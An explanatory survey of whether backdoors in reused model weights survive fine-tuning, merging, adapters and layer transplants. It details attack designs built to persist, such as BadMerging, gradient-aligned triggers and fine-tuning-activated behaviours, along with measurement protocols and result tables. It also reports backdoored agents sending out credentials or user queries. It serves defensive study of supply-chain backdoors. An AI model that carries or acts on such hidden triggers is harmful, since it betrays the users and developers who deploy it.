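# Whether transplanted or merged model components carry hidden behaviours into a target model

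## Backdoors, reused model parts and what it means to carry a behaviour over

A neural network consists of a fixed program and a very large set of numbers, called weights, which are set by training and determine how the program turns an input into an output. Developers seldom start from scratch. They build new models from weights that someone else has trained, or from pieces of several such sets. The new model inherits abilities from those weights, but it can also inherit a backdoor (or trojan), a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Whether the backdoor carries over depends on how the developer transfers the weights and what they are combined with.

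Training usually happens in stages. Pre-training on a broad collection of text or images produces a base model. Fine-tuning trains this model further on a smaller, more specific collection, such as medical questions or photographs of road signs, and changes the weights mostly by small amounts. An attacker can plant a backdoor at either stage by inserting altered examples into the data or by changing the training procedure.

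### Two examples of a backdoor

Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *BadMerging*, give an example with road signs. An image classifier labels a 120 km/h speed limit sign correctly. When the attacker's patch covers part of the picture, the same classifier labels it a stop sign. If x is the original image, δ the patch and m a grid with ones where the patch sits and zeros everywhere else, the triggered image is

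m × δ + (1 − m) × x

with the multiplication done pixel by pixel. The attack success rate is the share of such triggered images that the classifier assigns to the class the attacker chose. On ordinary images the classifier's accuracy stays where it was, so a normal test gives no warning.

A backdoor in a language model can change a general behaviour rather than produce one fixed answer. *Towards Merging-Conditional Backdoor Unalignment Against Large Language Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies backdoors that switch off a safety-trained chat model's refusals. The model still refuses requests for dangerous instructions, but it complies when a request contains the trigger, and the harmful output differs from one request to the next. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists single words, long text templates,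 topics, cues in another language and vectors that correspond to no written text as possible triggers.

Li and colleagues distinguish backdoors from safety drift, a general shift in what a model refuses after further training. Drift involves no trigger, so a drifted model misbehaves for anyone who asks, while a backdoored one misbehaves only for people who know the trigger or find it by chance. A model can have both faults, which complicates measurement, as in the case below of a target model that already misbehaves.

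### How developers reuse parts

The oldest route is further training, in which a developer downloads a model's complete weights and fine-tunes them for a new purpose. The new model starts with everything in the old one, and the fine-tuning may or may not overwrite it.

Merging needs no training. A developer takes several models of the same architecture, usually fine-tuned from the same base, and combines their weights arithmetically into one model that has some traits of each. The models that supply the weights are called donors, and the result is called the target model.

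An adapter is a small file of weight changes that a developer attaches to an existing model. The most common kind, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), changes each large weight matrix W by adding the product of two thin matrices, B and A. Kliukovkin (2026), in *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?*, writes the adapted layer's output for an input x as Wx + BAx. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the thin matrices have width 16, the adapter holds about 131,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W. An operator can add BA to W permanently or keep the two separate and compute both terms at each step. Both methods give the same output, so a backdoor in BA behaves the same either way.

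Developers also replace parts of a model with layers or groups of neurons from another. *NinaXander* (2026) joins language models of different architectures. The input passes through the early layers of one frozen model, a trained adapter translates the result, and the later layers of the other model produce the output. The switch can happen at layer 4, 8, 16 or 24.

Vocabulary transplants are a special case of replacement. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and has a table with one row of numbers, an embedding, for each token. A developer who wants a model to use another model's vocabulary has to supply rows for the new tokens, and may copy them from the donor's table or compute them from it. Li and colleagues list such changes to the embedding layer, along with merging and adapters, among the points where an attack can enter after fine-tuning.

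### How common reuse is

Most of this traffic goes through public hubs, websites where anyone can upload and download models. The largest, Hugging Face, held more than 3 million public models at the end of November 2026, and models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family numbered more than 170,000. Both figures come from 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), a Chinese news summary of Hugging Face's autumn report. Constellation Research, quoting the summer edition, reports roughly 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day over the first seven months of the year.

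Most of these derivatives are adapters. An undated table on the hub, *hf derivatives monthly*, lists 134,553 Qwen derivatives, of which 94,320 are adapters and 28,908 are fine-tuned models. When Kliukovkin searched on 24 November 2026 for adapters of just seven popular base models, he found 8,530 repositories. Among the adapters with a usable configuration file, 1% received 30% of the previous month's downloads, so a single bad adapter could reach a great many users or almost none.

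Merges are rarer, and the figures for them are poor. Chen and colleagues count over 160 merged derivatives of one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The merge column in *hf derivatives monthly* is all zeros, even for Qwen, so it is not evidence that merges are absent. The download history analysed in *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) is a better guide to use. Among the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, merged models accounted for 3.8% of downloads in 2023 and 1.3% in 2025, while models made with adapters and similar light methods accounted for 8.8% in 2025. These shares leave out less downloaded models and any merges that companies make privately.

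A reused model can itself be reused. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) mapped 1.86 million models and found 191,072 links from a parent to a fine-tuned child, including 40,922 chains of three generations. A few lineages ran to nearly 40 generations. A parent's description page is on average about twice as long as its child's, so someone who downloads a model several generations down may have little information about where its weights came from. These family trees are also incomplete, because they contain only the relationships that uploaders chose to declare.

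### The weight update and the merging formula

Subtract the base model's weights from those of a fine-tuned model, number by number, and what remains is the weight update, also called a task vector. It is everything that fine-tuning changed, and it includes whatever a backdoor needs that the base model did not already have. With n donors, merging adds their updates back to the base, each multiplied by a number:

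target = base + λ₁ × update₁ + λ₂ × update₂ + … + λₙ × updateₙ

The multiplier λ is the merging coefficient. An adapter fits the same formula, with BA as the update and a coefficient that the user can often set. For example, Kliukovkin notes that the program llama.cpp accepts a different adapter strength with each request.

Merging methods differ mainly in how they choose the coefficients and whether they edit the updates first. Simple averaging gives each of the n donors a coefficient of 1/n. Task arithmetic applies one fixed coefficient to all the updates; Zhang and colleagues use 0.3 regardless of the number of donors. TIES discards the small entries of each update, determines whether the remaining entries would on balance raise or lower each weight, and adds only the entries that move the weight in that direction.

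Merging methods can give the same weight different values. Suppose a weight is 0.50 in the base model, 0.90 in one donor and 0.40 in the other, so the updates are +0.40 and −0.10. Simple averaging gives 0.65. Task arithmetic with a coefficient of 0.3 gives 0.59, which is closer to the base. If neither update is small enough for TIES to discard, it drops the −0.10 because its sign conflicts with that of the larger update, and the same coefficient gives 0.62. All three methods shrink the first donor's change by an amount that its maker did not choose.

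DARE refines merging by randomly dropping entries of each update and enlarging the rest to compensate. AdaMerging gives each layer of each donor its own coefficient and tunes the coefficients on unlabelled data. Chen and colleagues describe all these merging methods with one expression, in which the developer transforms each update, combines the results and scales the total before adding it to the base model.

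The formula is linear in the weights, but the model's behaviour is not, so halving an update does not halve the attack success rate. A classifier outputs the class with the highest score, so the amount a trigger adds to the score of the attacker's class can shrink a good deal without any visible effect, and then a little more shrinkage makes the backdoor fail on most images. Ordinary abilities also depend on the coefficient. In *Audit Before You Merge*, Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026) merged four public adapters into an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. At full strength, the merge lowered the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 70.7% to 60.3%. With the same four adapters and every coefficient at 0.5, the score was 70.5%.

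### Four measurements

A high attack success rate in the finished model does not show that the behaviour came from the donor. To establish that, an investigator needs the rate in four places:

- in the donor alone;
- in the target before the move;
- in the target after the move;
- in a clean control, the same combination made with an untampered donor.

Each needs two runs, one with the trigger and one without, since a model that misbehaves equally often in both has a general fault and no backdoor. For an adapter, the target before the move is the model without the adapter. For a merge, it is the merge of the remaining donors. But if the investigator removes one of three models from a simple average, the coefficient of each of the other two rises from 1/3 to 1/2, so the before and after models differ in more than the presence of the suspect donor. The clean control avoids this because it keeps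 the number of donors and the coefficients the same.

The clean donor should match the suspect one as closely as possible, with the same base model, task and training but no tampering. Researchers who plant backdoors themselves can make such a donor, but someone who has downloaded a suspicious file usually cannot. They have to use another public model for the same task, which makes differences unrelated to tampering more likely.

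Read together, the four rates distinguish the possible outcomes. "High" and "low" refer to misbehaviour on inputs that contain the trigger.

| Outcome | Donor alone | Target before | Target after | Clean control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survives | High | Low | High | Low |
| Diluted | High | Low | In between | Low |
| Lost | High | Low | Low | Low |
| Appears only after combination | Low | Low | High | Low |
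| Side effect of combining | Either | Low | High | High |
| In the target already | Either | High | High | High |

Merging can weaken a backdoor or activate one that was dormant in the donor. Zhang and colleagues took existing backdoor attacks that worked well in a single fine-tuned image model and found that all of them fell below 20% success after merging. Their own attack, designed to survive merging, stayed above 90%. Chen and colleagues built a donor that refuses harmful requests with or without the trigger, but once a developer merges it with other models, the resulting model obeys the trigger. Testing the donor alone would not reveal this combination-activated backdoor. While designing it, they scored both the donor and the merged model with and without the trigger. Those are two of the four measurements, and the other two establish that the donor was responsible.

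The row for side effects covers changes that combining models causes by itself, which could otherwise be blamed on the donor. In experiments for their survey, Li and colleagues found that entirely benign fine-tuning examples can weaken the refusals of a safety-trained model. A backdoored donor and a clean one might therefore both produce a target that answers dangerous requests, and only a comparison with the clean control would show that the backdoor was not the cause.

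Ordinary carelessness can produce a similar illusion. One of the adapters that Aharon and colleagues examined had been trained for Llama 3 but was offered for Llama 3.1. Including it increased the merged model's drop in GSM8K score from 9.2 to 21.7 percentage points. Another adapter had an update so close to zero that attaching it changed nothing. An investigator who used that adapter to test whether a behaviour survives merging would have found that it doesn't, but only because the adapter had no effect even before merging. Measuring the donor alone catches this. Aharon and colleagues do much the same for ordinary abilities by scoring each adapter alone, the model without any adapter, and the merged model.

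### A target that already misbehaved

Suppose that a target answers 80% of harmful requests before the move because it never had safety training. After a merge with a backdoored donor, it answers 85% of the harmful requests that contain the trigger. Only the five-point rise could be evidence that the backdoor transferred, and the clean control may well account for it. If the merged model also answers 85% of harmful requests in the run without the trigger, then the trigger has no effect. Li and colleagues report that the same attack or defence can give very different results on a raw base model and on one with safety training, so a rate is hard to interpret without its starting point.

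It is harder to tell whether a donor carried a backdoor over when the target already responds to the trigger, as happens when the trigger was found in the base model that all the donors share. All four rates are then high. The donor may have brought a working copy of the backdoor, but the rate has no room to rise. The measurements therefore show that the target already had the behaviour, but not whether the donor contributed to it. Finding that out would require a target without the behaviour, which may not exist for a merge because merging normally requires a common base.

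### A behaviour that needs amplification

With one donor and a coefficient of 1, the merging formula gives back the donor. A coefficient of 3 gives a model that nobody trained, three times as far from the base as the donor and in the same direction. Zhang and colleagues assume coefficients between 0 and 1, and the common methods stay in that range, but the formula allows any value. Users can apply an adapter at more than its normal strength, and Aharon and colleagues found a coefficient of −0.5 for one adapter when they searched for the best coefficients on a small set of mathematics problems.

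An update might show no backdoor behaviour at strength 1 but make the target obey a trigger at strength 3. The donor's clean result at strength 1 is not enough to classify this in the table as a behaviour that appears only after combination, because the donor and the target were tested at different strengths. The investigator should also test the donor's update at strength 3 on the bare base model. If base + 3 × update responds to the trigger, the update already contained the behaviour, too weakly to show at strength 1, and the move carried it over. If the amplified donor does not respond and only the mixture does, the other parts supplied something that was missing, and the backdoor is combination-activated.

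The clean control needs the same threefold amplification, because a large enough multiple of any update will disrupt a model, and a disrupted classifier may favour one class even without a backdoor. A finding that a backdoor survives or is lost therefore applies only to the coefficient, or range of coefficients, tested.

### What the attacker controls

Nearly all the research assumes that the attacker supplies one part and does not control the other parts or how they are combined. Zhang and colleagues describe two settings. In one, the attacker publishes a model on an open hub, advertises its good performance and waits for someone to download it for a merge. In the other, several companies contribute models trained on private data to a joint merge, and one of the companies is dishonest. The attacker fully controls how the contributed model is trained but does not choose the merging method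 or its coefficients. The model must do its advertised job well, or nobody will use it.

An attacker with limited control over the merge can still damage tasks other than their own. Zhang and colleagues distinguish on-task attacks, in which the trigger leads to a class from the task the attacker's model was trained for, from off-task attacks, which affect a task from another donor's model. In their example, the attacker contributes a classifier of everyday objects and animals, and the merged model then misreads road signs, a skill that came from another donor's model.

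Chen and colleagues add a third party, the hub, which inspects the uploaded model for backdoors before a developer merges it. Their attacker does not know the inspection method or anything about the other models in the merge except that they come from the same base. The attacker presents the uploaded model as a specialist in safety, so the developer adds it hoping to make the result safer. Some research on combination-activated backdoors assumes instead that one attacker controls every part. Chen and colleagues consider that less realistic, and it is the stronger assumption when the parts come from unrelated accounts on a public hub.

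Li and colleagues describe attackers with other kinds of access, who tamper with someone else's training data, edit weights directly, or upload data to a commercial fine-tuning service whose weights they never see. The attack most specific to reused parts is also one of the easiest, since the attacker only has to release an adapter for others to download.

Current practice does little to keep out backdoored adapters. Kliukovkin reviewed 62 systems for running many adapters at once, and none addresses whether to admit an untrusted one. Aharon and colleagues drew 80 public adapters at random and checked only that each matched its declared base model and had an update large enough to matter, and six passed. Both checks concern quality, and a competently made backdoored adapter would pass them.

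## Inherited weights that are trained further

The simplest form of transfer is to take a whole model and train it further. Fine-tuning on clean data may change the weights a backdoor depends on, and it often partly removes the backdoor. But ordinary fine-tuning isn't designed to do this.

Fine-tuning measures the model's error on each training example and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. If no example contains the backdoor's trigger, the model's response to the trigger doesn't affect the error, so training doesn't directly correct it. The backdoor changes only as a side effect of updates to weights it shares with other behaviours. The same applies to fine-tuning after a merge or a vocabulary transplant.

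A short calculation shows which way the side effect goes. Let L be the model's error at the attacker's task, which is low when the backdoor works well. Let g be the gradient of L, the direction in which changing the weights raises L fastest, and let c be the gradient of the error on clean data. One step of clean fine-tuning subtracts η × c from the weights, where η is the step size. To a first approximation,

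new L = old L − η × (g · c)

If the two gradients point in similar directions, the product g · c is positive and clean training strengthens the backdoor. If they are at right angles, the backdoor is unchanged, and if they oppose each other, it weakens. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) use a similar analysis to derive two factors, the backdoor's strength at release and the compatibility of its gradient with that of the clean data. When they varied one factor and held the other roughly fixed, higher values of either were associated with a higher attack success rate after fine-tuning.

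### Frozen layers

Developers often train only part of an inherited model. In an image classifier, the early layers extract features such as edges and shapes, and the last few layers turn those features into a label. A developer with little data can freeze the early layers and train only the last few. This leaves any backdoor in the frozen layers unchanged.

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) tested whether a backdoor in a traffic sign detector carries over when the model is retrained. They trained a detector on US signs with a backdoor that made it mislabel triggered signs at random, and it classified only 1.3% of those signs correctly. Then, as an unsuspecting user might, they kept its convolutional layers, which extract the features, and retrained the rest from scratch on clean Swedish signs. The Swedish model classified 74.9% of clean signs and 61.6% of triggered signs correctly.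 A control model, built the same way from a US model without a backdoor, classified 72.7% and 70.2% correctly. The trigger therefore lowered accuracy by 13.3 percentage points in the first Swedish model and 2.5 in the control, a difference of about 11 points attributable to the inherited backdoor.

The hidden behaviour survived, but in a much weaker form. Certain neurons in the last frozen layer had fired only for the trigger in the US model, and they still did so in the Swedish one. But those neurons never fired while the new layers were being trained, which probably explains why only part of the effect carried over. When the researchers amplified the neurons' inputs tenfold before release, accuracy fell to 49.7% on triggered signs and 71.3% on clean signs. Stronger amplification reduced both further.

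*Regula Sub-rosa* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2019) introduces the latent backdoor, which the new layers complete as they are trained. Suppose an attacker wants a future face recognition system to mistake anyone wearing a certain mark for a particular employee. The released model has no label for that employee, so the attacker makes the mark produce the same internal features as the employee's face. When a company later adds the employee as a new class and trains the last layers on untampered photographs, those layers learn to connect the features with the employee's name. The system then also gives that name to anyone wearing the mark.

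With at most 50 images of the target class, the attack success rate in the fine-tuned model was 96.6% for handwritten digits and 100% for traffic signs, faces and irises. With a single image, it averaged between 46.6% and 92.4%. The released model had no output for the target class, so the success rate could not be measured there.

Training more layers was the defence that worked. In the face recognition experiment, Yao and colleagues placed the backdoor at layer 14 of 16, and the attack's success rate fell to 0% when fine-tuning included any earlier layer. However, the user does not know which layer the attacker chose, and training many layers on a small dataset lowered the model's accuracy on normal inputs. The attacker can also publish instructions that recommend freezing the layers whose training would remove the backdoor.

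### *Sleeper Agents* and a replication

Hubinger and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, tested whether the safety training used for chat models would remove a backdoor. They planted two kinds of backdoor in Claude models. When triggered, one made the model answer with a repeated hostile sentence, and the other made it write code with security flaws. They then tried three kinds of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning trained the models on examples of helpful and harmless answers. Reinforcement learning made the models' own high-scoring answers more likely. Adversarial training searched for inputs that brought out bad behaviour and penalised that behaviour.

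None of the three reliably removed the backdoors. After reinforcement learning, one version of the code backdoor inserted flaws slightly more often. Zhan and colleagues write that this could reflect noise or a general gain in ability. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better. Such a model looks safe on the testers' inputs but still misbehaves on the real trigger.

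*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) treats this result as a lower bound on the problem, arguing that if safety training fails against deception that researchers planted and know about, it can hardly be trusted against deception that arises by itself. That inference may not hold, because a behaviour trained in deliberately and at length may be harder to remove than an accidental one. Later work also suggests that the original result depends on how the backdoor was introduced.

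The undated Alignment Forum post *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes a replication with Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters. Before the experimenters fine-tuned them on clean data, all five models gave the hostile reply to every triggered prompt. The clean data was one of two datasets, ordinary helpful answers or answers in a pirate's voice. The models also differed in their backdoor training. For some, the normal answers came from a model that first reasoned in writing, with the reasoning deleted afterwards (distilled reasoning). One was trained with a different optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes.

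| Model | Backdoor training | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | Distilled reasoning | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70 billion | No distilled reasoning | Survived | Gone |
| 70 billion | Distilled reasoning, other optimiser | Survived | Gone |
| 8 billion | Distilled reasoning | Survived | Mostly gone |
| 8 billion | No distilled reasoning | Survived | Survived |

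Distilled reasoning made the backdoors less robust here, whereas Hubinger and colleagues had found that it made them more robust. The experimenters suspect that the pirate training worked because the new speaking style spread to triggered prompts and displaced the hostile reply. When they trained a pirate model to talk normally again, the backdoor came back, so "gone" in the table means absent from the output, though the backdoor may remain in the weights. In several runs on ordinary answers, the backdoor faded early and then returned as the same clean training continued. A developer who tested the model before the backdoor returned would have wrongly concluded that training had removed it.

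The treatment also used larger weight changes than usual and answers written by an unrelated model, and general abilities declined. However, training on ordinary answers removed the backdoors from three sleeper agents that other people had built, with little damage to general abilities.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

In recent experiments, clean fine-tuning usually weakens an ordinary backdoor, sometimes to nothing, while a backdoor designed to persist often survives. Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, planted both kinds in three language models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, using a task that labels film reviews as positive or negative, then fine-tuned the models on clean reviews. The ordinary backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to 70% in the smallest model, from 87% to 4% in the middle one and from 46% to 0% in the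 largest. The persistent backdoor stayed at 100% in all three, and at 99% or more after further training on programming and mathematics.

The persistent version relies on the gradient product in the formula above. Cui and colleagues chose a trigger for which the backdoor's gradient resembles that of the clean task. The cosine similarity between the two gradients was 0.60 (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle), compared with 0.20 for the plain backdoor. By the formula, even 0.20 should have helped the plain backdoor, but that backdoor weakened. The formula describes only one small step, and the researchers measured similarity only at the model's last layer, so the number is better for comparing backdoors than for predicting what will happen to any one of them.

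Zhan and colleagues studied agents that repair software. In their scenario, a marker in a code file makes the agent send the user's credentials to an attacker. Right after this behaviour was planted, it occurred on every triggered input. The researchers then trained each model with 3,000 updates of clean supervised fine-tuning, followed by 150 steps of reinforcement learning on real programming tasks.

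| Model size | Backdoor | At release | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | Plain | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | Plain | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | Plain | 100% | 7% | 8% |
| 7 billion | Built to persist | – | 74% | 76% |

Each rate comes from 100 triggered inputs, so differences of one or two points are not meaningful. The rates clearly fell during fine-tuning, with no comparable drop afterwards. Even a low rate can matter for an agent that encounters the trigger repeatedly. The attack on the plain 7-billion-parameter model succeeded 2% of the time when the trigger appeared at the first possible point. At that rate, 50 independent attempts would give the attacker about a 64% chance of at least one success.

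Other backdoors partly survive further training. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) reports one that still worked about 40% of the time after fine-tuning on an unrelated news classification task. The model's accuracy on that task was 91.55%, compared with 91.68% for a model fine-tuned from a clean base, a difference too small to reveal the backdoor.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), the backdoor entered during pre-training but became visible only after supervised fine-tuning had taught the model the format for issuing commands. In a 4-billion-parameter model, the attack's success rate with one trigger was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning and 92.7% after two further stages of clean training. With another trigger, the rates were 13.1% and 10.5%. These rates count a success if any of 32 attempts works, so they are not comparable with the single-attempt rates above. If all prompts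 were equally susceptible, 92% would correspond to roughly 8% per attempt.

Reinforcement learning can also make a backdoor much stronger. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (Lai, Carlini and colleagues, 2026) tested models with a hidden behaviour of passing the user's question to a server run by the attacker. Before reinforcement learning, the models did this in at most 0.2% of cases. After clean reinforcement learning, Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 did it in 40–98% of cases on inputs like those in training, and in 13–30% on unfamiliar ones. Training reinforced the behaviour because the server returned correct answers, which earned higher scores.

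This explains the difference from the software agents, which earned no reward for stealing credentials because the theft did not help repair the code. However, the reward can amplify the behaviour only if the model has network access during training and the behaviour already occurs now and then. When Lai and colleagues started from a checkpoint with fewer poisoned examples, the same 600 steps did not amplify the backdoor. In the successful Qwen run, the rate was exactly 0% for the first 144 steps and near 100% by step 300.

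### Behaviours that fine-tuning switches on

*Watch Your Steps* (Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues, ICLR 2026) describes an attack in which a user's own fine-tuning activates the hidden behaviour. In this attack, called FAB (finetuning-activated adversarial behaviours), the attacker searches for weights at which the model behaves normally but from which common kinds of fine-tuning, even on harmless data, lead towards a chosen misbehaviour. The basic form of FAB is not strictly a backdoor, because the fine-tuned model misbehaves without any trigger in the input, but the researchers also made a version that responds to a keyword.

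They tested three behaviours on models of up to 3 billion parameters. The first was to insert a brand name into answers. Before fine-tuning, the tampered Llama-3.2-1B and Phi-2 did so in 0.3% of responses. After 2,000 steps of fine-tuning the rates were:

| Fine-tuning data | Llama-3.2-1B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|
| General instructions | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Programming | 11.3% | 47.2% |
| Mathematics | 27.5% | 65.3% |
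| Medical questions | 48.3% | 43.8% |

Untampered models with the same fine-tuning stayed at or below 0.1%. The attack failed on general instructions, probably because such data train the model to give plain answers, which counteracts the advertising.

The second behaviour was complying with harmful requests. The clean control matters more here, because ordinary fine-tuning already weakens refusals. Before fine-tuning, a tampered Llama-3.2-3B complied with 3.1% of harmful requests, close to the original model's 4.4%. After fine-tuning, it complied with 55.5–94.7%, depending on the data, while the original model complied with 11.0–42.7% after the same fine-tuning. The third behaviour, refusing harmless requests, was the hardest to produce. After fine-tuning on mathematics, the tampered Llama refused 25.2% of harmless requests and the tampered Phi-2 refused 21.7%. Both refused less than 9%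 after fine-tuning on the other data.

The attack appears less robust to the user's choices than Gloaguen and colleagues claim, judging by their figures from the advertising case on Llama-3.2-1B. The behaviour lasted through 10,000 steps, at rates of 8–31%. It also appeared at a rate of 12% after training on preferences between pairs of answers, a method unlike the one the attack was designed for. But when the user trained an adapter instead of all the weights, the rates fell from 43.6% to 8.8% on medical questions, from 26.1% to 3.6% on mathematics and from 12.7% to 0.2% on programming. A different optimiser or step size brought most rates below 5%. Most Qwen derivatives are adapters, so training all the weights, the setting in which the attack works best, is probably not the most common choice.

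An attacker who publishes a popular model can still succeed even if the attack fails in many of the copies that people fine-tune. Safety tests on the released model cannot rule out a behaviour that appears only after fine-tuning. Testing again after fine-tuning can reveal it, and in these experiments it appeared within a few hundred steps.

### What separates removal from survival

The content of the training data appears to matter most. If the developer knows the trigger, training on examples that pair it with correct answers directly penalises the backdoor's response. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained two models to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. They then fine-tuned the models on 1,000 questions that contained such hints but had correct reasoning and answers.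 The share of otherwise correct answers that a hint turned wrong fell from 70.3% to 5.9% in GPT-OSS-20B and from 71.9% to 3.9% in Qwen3-4B. Both models ended up more resistant to hints than they were before being trained to cheat, when the shares were 26.1% and 19.8%.

Even when this treatment reduces the behaviour to a low rate, further training can bring it back. He et al. trained the repaired models further, on the original bad data and on unrelated reasoning examples, and found that simple fine-tuning often left the behaviour easy to reactivate. Repairs made with their method, which also trains the model to recover after it has begun a bad answer, usually lasted longer. The exception was Qwen3-4B with a known trigger, where simple fine-tuning held up better against large amounts of bad data.

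A developer who doesn't know the trigger can only hope that further training removes the backdoor as a side effect, and measures that preserve the model's other abilities can preserve the backdoor too. When Cui and colleagues fine-tuned their 1.5-billion-parameter model on programming and mathematics alone, the persistent backdoor's success rate fell to 67%, and accuracy on film reviews fell to about 81%. Mixing clean reviews back into the training data, a common way to prevent forgetting, raised accuracy on reviews to 88% and the backdoor's success rate to 100%. Freezing part of the weights also kept the backdoor's success rate at 100%, but programming accuracy dropped to 9.8%.

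Further training can weaken or remove an inherited backdoor, but not reliably. Zhan and colleagues found that further fine-tuning on the same data reduced what was left of the backdoor in their 7-billion-parameter model but did not eliminate it. In the Llama replication, the pirate training removed the backdoor more than ten times faster when each weight change was three times as large.

How a backdoor is planted also affects whether it survives further training. Cui and colleagues tested an attack that edits the weights directly, as well as training on poisoned examples. The weight-editing attack was weaker at release, with success rates of 49–69%, but it still worked 51–55% of the time after both rounds of clean fine-tuning. By then, the plain trained backdoor had almost disappeared from the two larger models. Li and colleagues found that weight-editing attacks that had worked on older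 models had less effect on recent ones, so this persistence may not extend to current systems.

Model size is a poor predictor of how well a backdoor survives further training. In the tests by Zhan and colleagues, the plain backdoor survived best in the middle-sized model, and in the Llama replication the most persistent backdoor was in one of the small models. Li and colleagues also found that attack effectiveness did not rise steadily with size.

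## Which backdoors survive when weights are averaged

Merging weakens an ordinary backdoor by scaling down the weight changes that make its trigger work. It cannot teach the model to ignore the trigger, because it involves no training. The merging formula multiplies the donor's whole update, including those changes, by a coefficient that is usually well below 1. With a coefficient of 0.3, the donor's contribution moves each weight only 30% of the way from its base value to its donor value. An attacker who trained the donor until the trigger worked at full strength cannot be sure it will still work at 30%.

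Some attacks get around this by making the backdoor work over a wide range of coefficients. Others produce backdoors that work only after the merge, and a later section covers these.

### BadMerging

BadMerging was the first attack designed for merging. Zhang and colleagues tested it on image classifiers built from CLIP, a pre-trained model with two encoders. The image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, its features, and the text encoder does the same for a class name such as "stop sign". The classifier chooses the class name whose features are most similar to the picture's. The researchers fine-tuned only the image encoder of each donor, so all the donors shared one text encoder. The merged model could then classify pictures for any donor's task, given that task's class names.

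In the main experiment, they merged one bad donor with five clean ones. The bad donor's task was CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 everyday classes. The clean donors' tasks were cars, scenes, satellite images, traffic signs and pets. One of the merging methods, RegMean, calculates the coefficients for each layer so that the layer's outputs stay close to those of the donors. The attack success rates were:

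| Attack | Donor alone | Task arithmetic | TIES | RegMean | AdaMerging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (fixed patch) | 100% | 5.0% | 2.0% | 1.2% | 3.8% |
| Dynamic Backdoor (optimised patch) | 100% | 20.9% | 12.9% | 5.4% | 28.3% |
| BadMerging, on-task | 100% | 98.1% | 99.3% | 96.7% | 99.5% |
| BadMerging, off-task | – | 96.3% | 90.3% | 89.2% | 95.0% |

Zhang and colleagues say that merging cut the earlier attacks' success rates to below 20%, although Dynamic Backdoor stayed above 20% under two of the merging methods. Its success rate still fell by at least 70 percentage points in every merge, while BadMerging's barely fell.

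The on-task attack aimed at a class from CIFAR-100. The off-task attack made the merged model label cars with the patch as an Acura RL, a class from another donor's task. The off-task attacker needs the name of the target class and a few pictures of it, but doesn't need to know the other car classes or which donors the developer will choose. With "stop sign" as the target, the off-task attack succeeded in 93–99% of cases.

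Merging more models weakened the attack slightly. Under task arithmetic, on-task success fell from 100% in a merge of two models to 92.5% in a merge of eight, and off-task success fell from 97.2% to 93.8%. The six-model merge averaged 76.4% accuracy on ordinary pictures with the on-task backdoor and 76.5% without it, so an accuracy test would not have revealed the attack.

### A worked example

A simplified calculation shows why one backdoor disappears at a coefficient where another survives. Take a single triggered picture, and suppose that the scores change linearly with the bad donor's coefficient λ and that the other donors have no effect on them. The base model scores the right class 4 points above the wrong one. The backdoored donor scores the wrong class 6 points above the right one. The wrong class's lead in the merged model is then

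lead = −4 × (1 − λ) + 6 × λ = −4 + 10λ

and the answer flips only when λ exceeds 0.4.

Suppose the attacker has found a different patch that reduces the base model's lead for the right class to 0.5 before anyone plants a backdoor. If the donor still prefers the wrong class by 6, the wrong class's lead after merging is −0.5 + 6.5λ, and the answer flips when λ exceeds about 0.08.

| Patch | Answer flips above | Wrong class's lead at λ = 0.3 | Wrong class's lead at λ = 0.1 |
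|---|---|---|---|
| No effect on the base | 0.40 | −1.00 | −3.00 |
| Already confuses the base | 0.08 | +1.45 | +0.15 |

At a coefficient of 0.3, which is usual for task arithmetic, only the second patch works. At 0.1, the coefficient for each model in a simple average of ten, the second patch still works, but by a margin of only 0.15. If the nine clean donors together add more than 0.15 to the correct class's lead, the merged model answers correctly.

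More generally, if the base model scores the right class higher by a and the donor scores the wrong class higher by b, the threshold is a / (a + b). The threshold varies by picture, and the attack success rate at a given coefficient is the share of triggered pictures whose thresholds lie below it. If many pictures have similar thresholds, lowering the coefficient slightly can reduce the success rate from nearly 100% to nearly zero.

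An attacker can lower the threshold by making a smaller or b larger, and BadMerging does both. The attacker first searches for a patch that pushes the unmodified base model towards the target class. The attacker then trains the donor to respond to that patch so strongly that a blend of the base's and donor's features also gives the target class. Under task arithmetic, the special patch without the backdoor training succeeded 18.2% of the time, and the training with an ordinary patch 21.8%. Together they succeeded 98.1% of the time, much more than the sum of the two, as expected if many pictures came close to the threshold with either measure alone but crossed it only with both.

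### Backdoor vectors and two kinds of trigger

A donor's weight update mixes the backdoor with whatever the donor learned for its advertised task. Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Vectors*, separate the two by subtraction. They fine-tune one model with the backdoor and another without it, from the same base and for the same task, and define

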